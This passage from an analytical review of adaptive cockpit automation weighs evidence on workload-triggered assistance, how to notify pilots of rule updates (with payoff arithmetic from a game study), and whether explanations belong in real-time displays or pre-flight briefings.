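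This ranking would favour the workload assistant, but it is hard to know how reliable the ranking is. Johnson gives no estimate for any type of trigger and doesn't say how many studies used each. Johnson also doesn't list the 35 studies or give figures for how much their results varied, despite promising those figures in the methods section. The three confidence intervals all extend exactly 0.25 either side of the estimate, which would be unusual for outcomes measured by different sets of studies, though the figures are approximate and rounding may be part of the reason. For now, the ranking is better treated as a hypothesis.

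The pooled effects also don't measure the benefit of showing people the trigger, because they compare adaptive systems with non-adaptive ones. Johnson still recommends that the display show the current mode and preferably the reason for it, as in "Assisting because high workload detected". That conflicts with the Army's default, although one line of text takes much less attention than a panel with a graph and settings.

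If state-based triggers really are the best, the display matters more. A pilot can see an engine warning and can usually tell that altitude has drifted, but can't see a workload score unless it is displayed. Without the score and its threshold, the pilot would have to guess why the assistant acted.

### When the rule has changed

The automation in the Army and student experiments followed the same rule throughout, so neither experiment shows what people need after an update. Bansal and colleagues designed a game that comes closer, because its AI, Marvin, changed halfway through. The game's payoffs can be used to estimate the value of different notices about an update.

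Suppose Marvin is wrong about a fixed 20 percent of objects, and a player has learned exactly which ones. The player accepts the other 80 percent, at 4 cents each, and earns $0.80\times4=3.2$ cents per round. An update then raises Marvin's accuracy to 85 percent, but all of the remaining errors are on objects that it used to get right. If the player carries on as before, 65 percent of objects now bring a correct label and 15 percent a wrong one, which costs 16 cents:

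$$0.65\times4-0.15\times16=0.2\ \text{cents per round}$$

The better version of Marvin has nearly wiped out the player's earnings. What a notice could recover depends on its content:

| What the player knows after the update | Earnings per round |
|---|---|
| Only where the old version made mistakes | 0.2 cents |
| That Marvin is now 85 percent accurate, so the player accepts every label | 1.0 cents |
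| Exactly where the new version makes mistakes | 3.4 cents |

This is a worst case, with perfectly predictable errors and no overlap between old and new, and Bansal and colleagues compared different updates rather than different notices. But it suggests that the usual release note about improved accuracy is much less useful than a description of where the system's behaviour has changed. "No takeover between 60 and 70 any more" would help the pilot more than "5 percent fewer unwanted takeovers".

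Even a good notice may not change what people expect a system to do. Biswas and colleagues found that people usually didn't change their reported belief about an AI's accuracy after seeing whether its answer was right. Pilots also miss many mode changes that the cockpit displays correctly. Designers should therefore test whether people predict the system's behavior differently after reading a notice. Asking whether they saw it or found it clear could make the notice seem more effective than it is.

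Researchers could raise the workload assistant's limit from 60 to 70 between two sessions, notify only half of the pilots, and then ask all of them whether the assistant will take over at 65. If 50 percent of the pilots without a notice answered correctly and 75 percent of the others did, the study would need about 55 pilots in each group, or 110 in total, for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. The Army study had 24 pilots. Asking each pilot several questions would reduce the number needed, as long as the answers didn't reveal the new limit.

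### Before, during or after the flight

Researchers also disagree about when to give people this information. The National Academies report attributes the case for real-time displays to Endsley and to a 2015 US Air Force report, and the case for briefings and debriefings to Miller (2021). Endsley worries about outdated mental models, while Miller worries that operators lack spare attention.

The committee leaves the question open for research. In fast-moving operations, though, it expects operators to base decisions mainly on real-time displays, while explanations mostly improve the mental model they will use next time.

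In the experiment by Mercado and colleagues and in the supply-robot experiment, people used reasons and projections in real time without reporting more workload, which supports Endsley on that point. Neither experiment tested her argument about learning, because neither examined a system whose rule changed. The arithmetic from Marvin's payoffs supports her premise that an outdated mental model can be expensive, but a briefing about the new errors would help the player as much as a display would.

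The slower responses in the replication by Stowers and colleagues and the lower comprehension scores in the Army study support Miller's view. The aviators had learned the rule beforehand, so their sessions without the panel resemble flying after a briefing, which suggests that a briefing can be enough when the rule stays fixed. But the Army evidence for Miller is weaker if the panel improved multitasking, as the averages indicate. The study also can't show how much the training contributed, because every aviator had the same training.

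There is less evidence about debriefings. Tatasciore and colleagues told students after every mission whether the program's advice and their own decision had been right, and in the first experiment students accepted more of the correct advice in the second part of the session. Everyone received the feedback, so practice alone could explain the change. Records of each adaptation, with its trigger and expected effect, would give a pilot more information in a debriefing than a list of right and wrong decisions.

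Much of the dispute may depend on how far a rule can change between briefings. With the logistic rule and a learning rate of 0.01, ten refusals at a score of 65 raise the assistant's limit by less than 0.4 points, so the pilot's pre-flight briefing is still accurate at landing. At a rate of 1, the first refusal raises the limit by 3.7 points. If each stored refusal raises the limit by five points, two refusals make the briefing wrong by ten points even though the assistant has learned nothing. Miller's approach therefore suits a system that changes in a weekly update, while Endsley's argument is strongest for one that learns or builds up context during the flight.

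The experiment with the raised limit could test this directly if one group of pilots read about the change in a briefing and another saw it on the display. The researchers would have to run it at both low and high workload, because Miller's objection is about the moments when pilots have no attention to spare. They should also include a version in which the limit changes again after the briefing.
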